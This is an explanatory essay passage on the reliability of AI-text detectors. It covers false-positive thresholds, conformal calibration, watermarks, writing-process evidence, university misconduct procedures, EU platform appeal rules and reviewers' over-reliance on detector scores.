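The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* reports a test of five detectors on ten of the Guild's own articles, all from 2022 or earlier. Pangram scored every article as 0% AI, Originality.ai scored them all at 1% or less, and Grammarly's detector scored them all at 9% or less. ZeroGPT's scores ranged from 5% to 76%, with four articles above 50%. Sidekicker.ai scored all ten between 71% and 100%.

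A test on ten articles can identify a very bad detector, but it is too small to confirm that a detector is good. By the calculation used for Epoch AI's 495 passages, a detector that flags none of the ten could still have a false-positive rate of up to 26%. The articles also came from a single organisation, so the test is weak evidence about other kinds of writing.

### Thresholds for short texts and for groups

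Short texts need a stricter threshold because their scores are noisier. Suppose a detector's score is an average over the words of a text, with a mean of 0 for human writing and 6 for machine text. If the standard deviation is 1 for texts of 400 words, it will be about 2 for texts of 100 words, because an average over a quarter as many words varies twice as much. A single threshold of 3 then flags 0.13% of the long human texts and 6.7% of the short ones. A threshold of 6 for short texts would flag only 0.13% of the human ones, but it would miss half of the machine ones. Turnitin avoids the problem by not assessing short texts.

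An institution could also set different thresholds for different groups of writers. Suppose most writers' scores average 0, one group's average 1, and machine text's average 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. Flagging scores above 2.58 wrongly flags 0.5% of most writers' texts but 5.8% of the group's. Raising the group's threshold to 3.58 lowers its rate to 0.5%. If machine text scores the same whoever submits it, the detector then misses 34% of the machine text the group submits, compared with 8% for everyone else.

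Length is easy to measure, but a writer's first language, dialect or disability is not. A school would have to ask students for sensitive information, and students who used a chatbot would have a reason to claim to belong to the group with the lenient threshold. The school could avoid both problems by using a threshold of 3.58 for everyone. It would then miss a third of all machine text, which may be acceptable if a flag can end someone's degree.

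### Statistical guarantees

Under Jabarian and Imas's policy cap, an institution must choose a maximum false-positive rate. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, can set a threshold to meet such a cap without assuming that scores follow a bell curve or any other shape.

Suppose a school has 19 essays that it knows people wrote, and it flags a new essay only if a detector scores it higher than all 19. If a person wrote the new essay under the same conditions, each of the 20 essays is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of wrongly flagging the new one is 5%. This is true even if the detector is bad, though a bad detector would catch little machine text.

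More generally, let *n* be the number of verified human essays and α the cap. The school sets its threshold at the *j*th-highest human score and flags anything above it, where *j* is the largest whole number that satisfies:

$$\frac{j}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

If *j* comes out as 0, the school has too few essays to flag anything under that cap. These are the minimum numbers:

| Cap on false positives | Verified human essays needed |
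|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.5% | 199 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of essays the school might have collected, so the true false-positive rate for any one set may be above the cap. With 199 essays and a cap of 0.5%, there is about a one-in-seven chance that the true rate is above 1%. That chance falls below 1% with 1,999 essays and the threshold at the tenth-highest score.

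The argument holds only if the new essay is as likely as any of the old ones to have the highest score. It fails if the new writer differs from the writers in the collection. In the illustration above, a threshold set on standard-English essays flagged 5.8% of one group instead of 0.5%. The argument also fails as human writing changes over time, which test-time adaptation is meant to address. If the vendor updates the detector, the school has to score the verified essays again.

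Selective checking also invalidates the guarantee. Suppose a teacher tests only the tenth of human essays that seem most formulaic, and these include all the human essays that the detector would wrongly flag. A false-positive rate of 0.5% across the class becomes 5% among the essays she tests. To keep the guarantee, a school must either check every essay or calibrate the detector on essays that teachers selected in the same way.

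Even when the guarantee holds overall, the rate of wrong flags may be high for a minority. If the group with higher scores makes up 2% of both the verified essays and the new ones, a threshold of about 2.65 keeps the overall rate at 0.5%, but the detector wrongly flags 5% of that group and only 0.4% of everyone else. Conformal methods can give each group its own guarantee if each has its own set of verified essays. With four groups and three ranges of length, capping the rate at 0.5% for each combination would require at least 2,388 verified essays, and many more to make the actual rates depend less on luck.

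### Verified human writing

Every such guarantee therefore depends on human text of known origin from the kinds of people whose writing the filter will screen. The same text can improve training, as the Enron emails did for Pangram. A platform that screens for anomalies could also base its definition of normal writing on verified posts, so that a growing volume of machine text would not change the norm.

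Public collections of human writing are convenient for setting a detector's threshold, but they can mislead. The science writer Janelle Shane tested passages from her 2019 book, and one detector rated one of them as machine-written with 98.7% confidence. In the NPR report, the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch explains that text from a language model's training data is unusually predictable to that model. A perplexity detector calibrated on famous books would therefore get a stricter threshold than it needs for new writing. A trained classifier could instead get a threshold that is too loose for unpublished work, because it may classify the books as human too easily if they were among its training examples.

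Private writing from before 2022 avoids most of this contamination, but it is ageing, and an institution may not have permission to use it. Essays from supervised exams are current, but people write differently in an hour without sources than they do in coursework. Writing in minority dialects is even harder to collect because software often misidentifies dialect, as Deas and colleagues found. A reference set therefore probably needs speakers of the dialect to contribute or check the text.

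### Marks on machine text

Developers could instead make machine text easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into "green" and "red" halves at every step, and the model slightly favours green. Someone with the key can then count the green words. A person who doesn't know the key will choose green about half the time, in any dialect or style.

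If 140 of 200 words are green, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is less than one in ten million. This is a much better basis for an accusation than resemblance to a chatbot's style. The evidence is weaker for short posts. With 14 green words out of 20, the same proportion, the probability is about 6%. Repeated phrases and quotations from a chatbot can also make the test unreliable, because their words are not chosen independently.

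Watermarks do little to prove that a person wrote something. Some developers may not add them, people can run freely available models without them, and rewriting the text brings the share of green words back towards half. Watermarks also don't distinguish sentences a chatbot polished from sentences it invented, so an institution would still have to decide which uses its rules allow. But they could help with the broader problem that most text is machine-generated. If developers removed watermarked text before training an anomaly filter, machine text would make up a smaller share of the filter's examples of normal writing, even if the unmarked machine text remained.

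The novelist Bartz writes in *So...how can you prove your work's not AI-generated?* that many "made-by-human" badges rely on the honour system. A false claim carries almost no risk unless someone checks it. If such badges became normal, an honest writer without one might also look suspicious.

### Records of the writing process

Notes, drafts and a document's editing history can show how a text developed. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for students in England and Wales, considers it helpful for universities to ask accused students for notes and drafts. The OIA's *Casework note* advises universities that rely on file metadata to explain what they think the data show and let the student respond.

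Essay plans and preparatory work helped to expose an unfair decision against an autistic student who had received a mark of zero. The ombudsman's case summary, the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, found that the panel had not properly considered this material. The panel had also compared the essay with earlier work without sharing all of that evidence. The ombudsman upheld the complaint, and the student later reported that the university had reconsidered and found no misconduct.

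Records of the writing process are better for supporting a claim of authorship than for disproving it. Some people have few records because they compose in their heads, write on paper or delete their drafts. Records can also be faked, since someone can have a chatbot write an essay and then retype it slowly, with a few false starts. Software that looks for typical typing patterns could again flag people for being unusual, because a person who dictates or uses other assistive technology may produce an unusual record.

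Proving authorship can require writers to give up a lot of privacy. Officers at Australian Catholic University asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended. One wrongly accused student told Bergin that staff were "not police" but that students complied because they feared having to repeat a course. Search histories can reveal illness, religion or money troubles unrelated to an essay. A less intrusive system would keep the record on the writer's device and let the writer choose which parts to disclose, without treating a refusal as proof of guilt.

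### Judging the work instead of its origin

Many institutions can avoid deciding whether a person or a machine wrote a text. A magazine can reject a story because it is dull. Neil Clarke, whose science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* had to close submissions temporarily in 2023 because of a flood of machine text, told NPR that submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation". A moderation system can remove threats and spam under the same rules for people and machines. It can also rely less on style by using evidence of conduct, such as hundreds of identical messages from one account.

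Checking content can be more reliable than guessing whether a machine wrote it. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) describes a University of Groningen student who asked ChatGPT to reorganise his reference list and ended up with errors in it. He admitted this and produced an earlier list without invented sources. The examination board still found fraud, partly because three works cited in the text were missing from the list and seemed to be AI inventions. The judge at the Council of State, the Netherlands' highest court for such disputes, searched online and found a matching source for each. According to OOG Groningen's *AI maakt zooitje van scriptie RUG-student* (2026), the court held that the university should have had doubts about calling it fraud.

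The student had used AI, so this was not a case of software mistaking human prose for machine text. The court's method would also work in such cases, because anyone can check whether a source exists. But judging the work itself doesn't remove every bias. The moderation systems that wrongly flagged dialect were judging content, and the admissions officers who disliked AI-sounding essays thought they were rating quality.

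Sometimes the rules themselves concern who or what wrote the text. An exam is meant to measure what the student can do, so submitting a chatbot's answer is a breach even if the answer is good. The OIA rejected a complaint from a student who had told examiners that AI helped write a dissertation but had not declared it on the form. Publishing contracts can have similar rules. Authors Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question* warns that more than a minimal amount of undisclosed AI text may entitle a publisher to end the agreement.

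Supervision is the most direct remedy in exams, because it shows who or what wrote the work without a detector. The law firm Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education* recommends supervised writing, oral exams or several stages of drafts. The University of Sydney's "two-lane" system allows AI in some assessments, so authorship matters in fewer pieces of work. But supervised exams take staff time and can't easily replace a dissertation or a long research project.

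An oral exam after an accusation is less reliable than one that every student takes. In a complaint that the OIA upheld, an international student had to discuss coursework some time after submitting it and said that the delay had affected their recall. The panel decided that the student had not shown a good understanding of the work and gave it a mark of zero. A student who is nervous or working in a second language could fail such a test even if they wrote the work themselves.

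### Fair review at universities

Guidance from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) puts the burden of proof on the university, which should explain the accusation in writing, share all relevant evidence, including the detector's report, and give reasons for its decision and penalty. The university should also consider whether its assumptions are biased against disabled students or people writing in a second language. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025) reports that the OIA published this guidance with summaries of six complaints.

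A panel can misunderstand a student's answer even in a proper hearing. Aformeziem's *Catching the wrong students* describes a student working in a second language who told a panel about looking up synonyms on Google. The panel treated this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. The OIA partly upheld the student's complaint and found, among other things, that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

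American courts have also concentrated on procedure. Steptoe contrasts Newby's case with *Yang v. Neprash*, in which the University of Minnesota had expelled a doctoral student for allegedly using AI in an exam. The professor had relied on differences from the student's earlier style and on ideas not taught in class, rather than on a detector. A federal court dismissed the student's complaint in October 2025 because he had received detailed notice, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal. The ruling shows that a university can win without a detector, though not that the professor's inference was correct.

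Fair procedures also have to be quick enough to help the person flagged. Newby waited more than a year for a judge to clear his record, and the Australian nursing student was looking for her first job while the university considered her case. Institutions could reduce the damage by delaying any penalty or transcript note until the review is over.

### What EU law requires of platforms

Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, social media platforms must normally send users in the European Union a statement of reasons when removing or demoting their posts as illegal or against platform rules. The statement must identify the facts and the rule behind the decision, explain how to contest it, and disclose whether automated software found the post or made the decision.

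The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and the platform may not decide them by automated means alone. If the complaint fails, the user can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The user pays little or nothing, and the body should normally decide within 90 days, but its decision isn't binding. The user can also go to court.

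These protections have gaps for human writers. Platforms need not send a statement of reasons for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, so a person whose post a filter mistakes for part of a spam campaign might get no explanation. Small companies are exempt from the rules on complaints and outside settlement. The act also doesn't cover universities marking essays or publishers turning down manuscripts.

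Platforms must publish how many complaints they receive, how many decisions they reverse, and indicators of their automated systems' accuracy. The largest platforms must break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. This breakdown could expose a system that works badly in Hungarian, but a filter that works well in standard German and badly in Bavarian could still look accurate, because Bavarian is not reported separately.

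The reversal rate, or the share of appeals that succeed, depends on who appeals, so it is not a reliable measure of how often a platform wrongly removes posts. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 10,000 posts and only 500 of the people who wrote them appeal, along with 500 people whose posts did break the rules. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, the reversal rate is 50%, although 95% of the wrong removals remain in place. If another 4,000 people whose posts were correctly removed also appealed, the rate would fall to 10% without any change in the filter or the reviewers. To estimate its error rate, the platform would have to review a random sample of all its decisions, including those that nobody appeals.

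### Reviewers who trust the score

A human review does little good if the reviewer simply agrees with the software. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Turnitin warns schools not to use its AI score as the sole basis for action against a student. The large school district of Broward, Florida, says it uses the tool to start conversations and not for grading. Australian Catholic University says it immediately dismissed any case where the detector's report was the only evidence, but documents that Bergin's news organisation obtained indicate that staff regularly relied on the report alone.

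The way detectors present their results may make the problem worse. deBoer argues in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* that many people read Pangram's "100% AI" as complete confidence, when the number is meant to be the share of the text that AI wrote. He offers no survey to support this, but the mistake is easy to make. A student whose essay scores 100% is not necessarily more likely to have used AI than one whose essay scores 40%.

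Scores can also vary between checks. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth quotes a journalist who rechecked three *Wall Street Journal* opinion pieces that researchers had used Pangram to identify as AI-generated. On Pangram's website, one came out as entirely human, one as 44% AI and one as entirely AI. Different software versions or slightly different copies of the articles might explain this. An institution should therefore keep the exact text it checked, the detector's version and the full report, so that the accused person can repeat the test.

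The usual standard of proof offers less protection than it may seem to. In the earlier illustration, where a machine wrote 10% of posts, about 91% of flags were correct. A panel that asked only whether AI use was more likely than not could uphold every flag, including the wrong ones. Suppose a flagged student then produces drafts of a kind ten times as common among honest writers as among those who used AI. The probability that a machine wrote the essay falls from 91% to 51%, but a panel that ignored the drafts would still put it at 91%.

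Reviewers could write down their own judgement before they see the score, which would at least show how often the score changes their minds. But hiding the score completely could be a mistake, because scores from a well-calibrated system reduced wrong recalls in the mammogram study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues. People's unaided suspicions are also a poor check on a detector, because both may react to the same formulaic phrasing. A teacher's remark that an essay "sounds like AI" therefore adds little to the score. Drafts, real sources and a student's ability to explain the argument promptly are more useful, since they don't depend on how the prose sounds.
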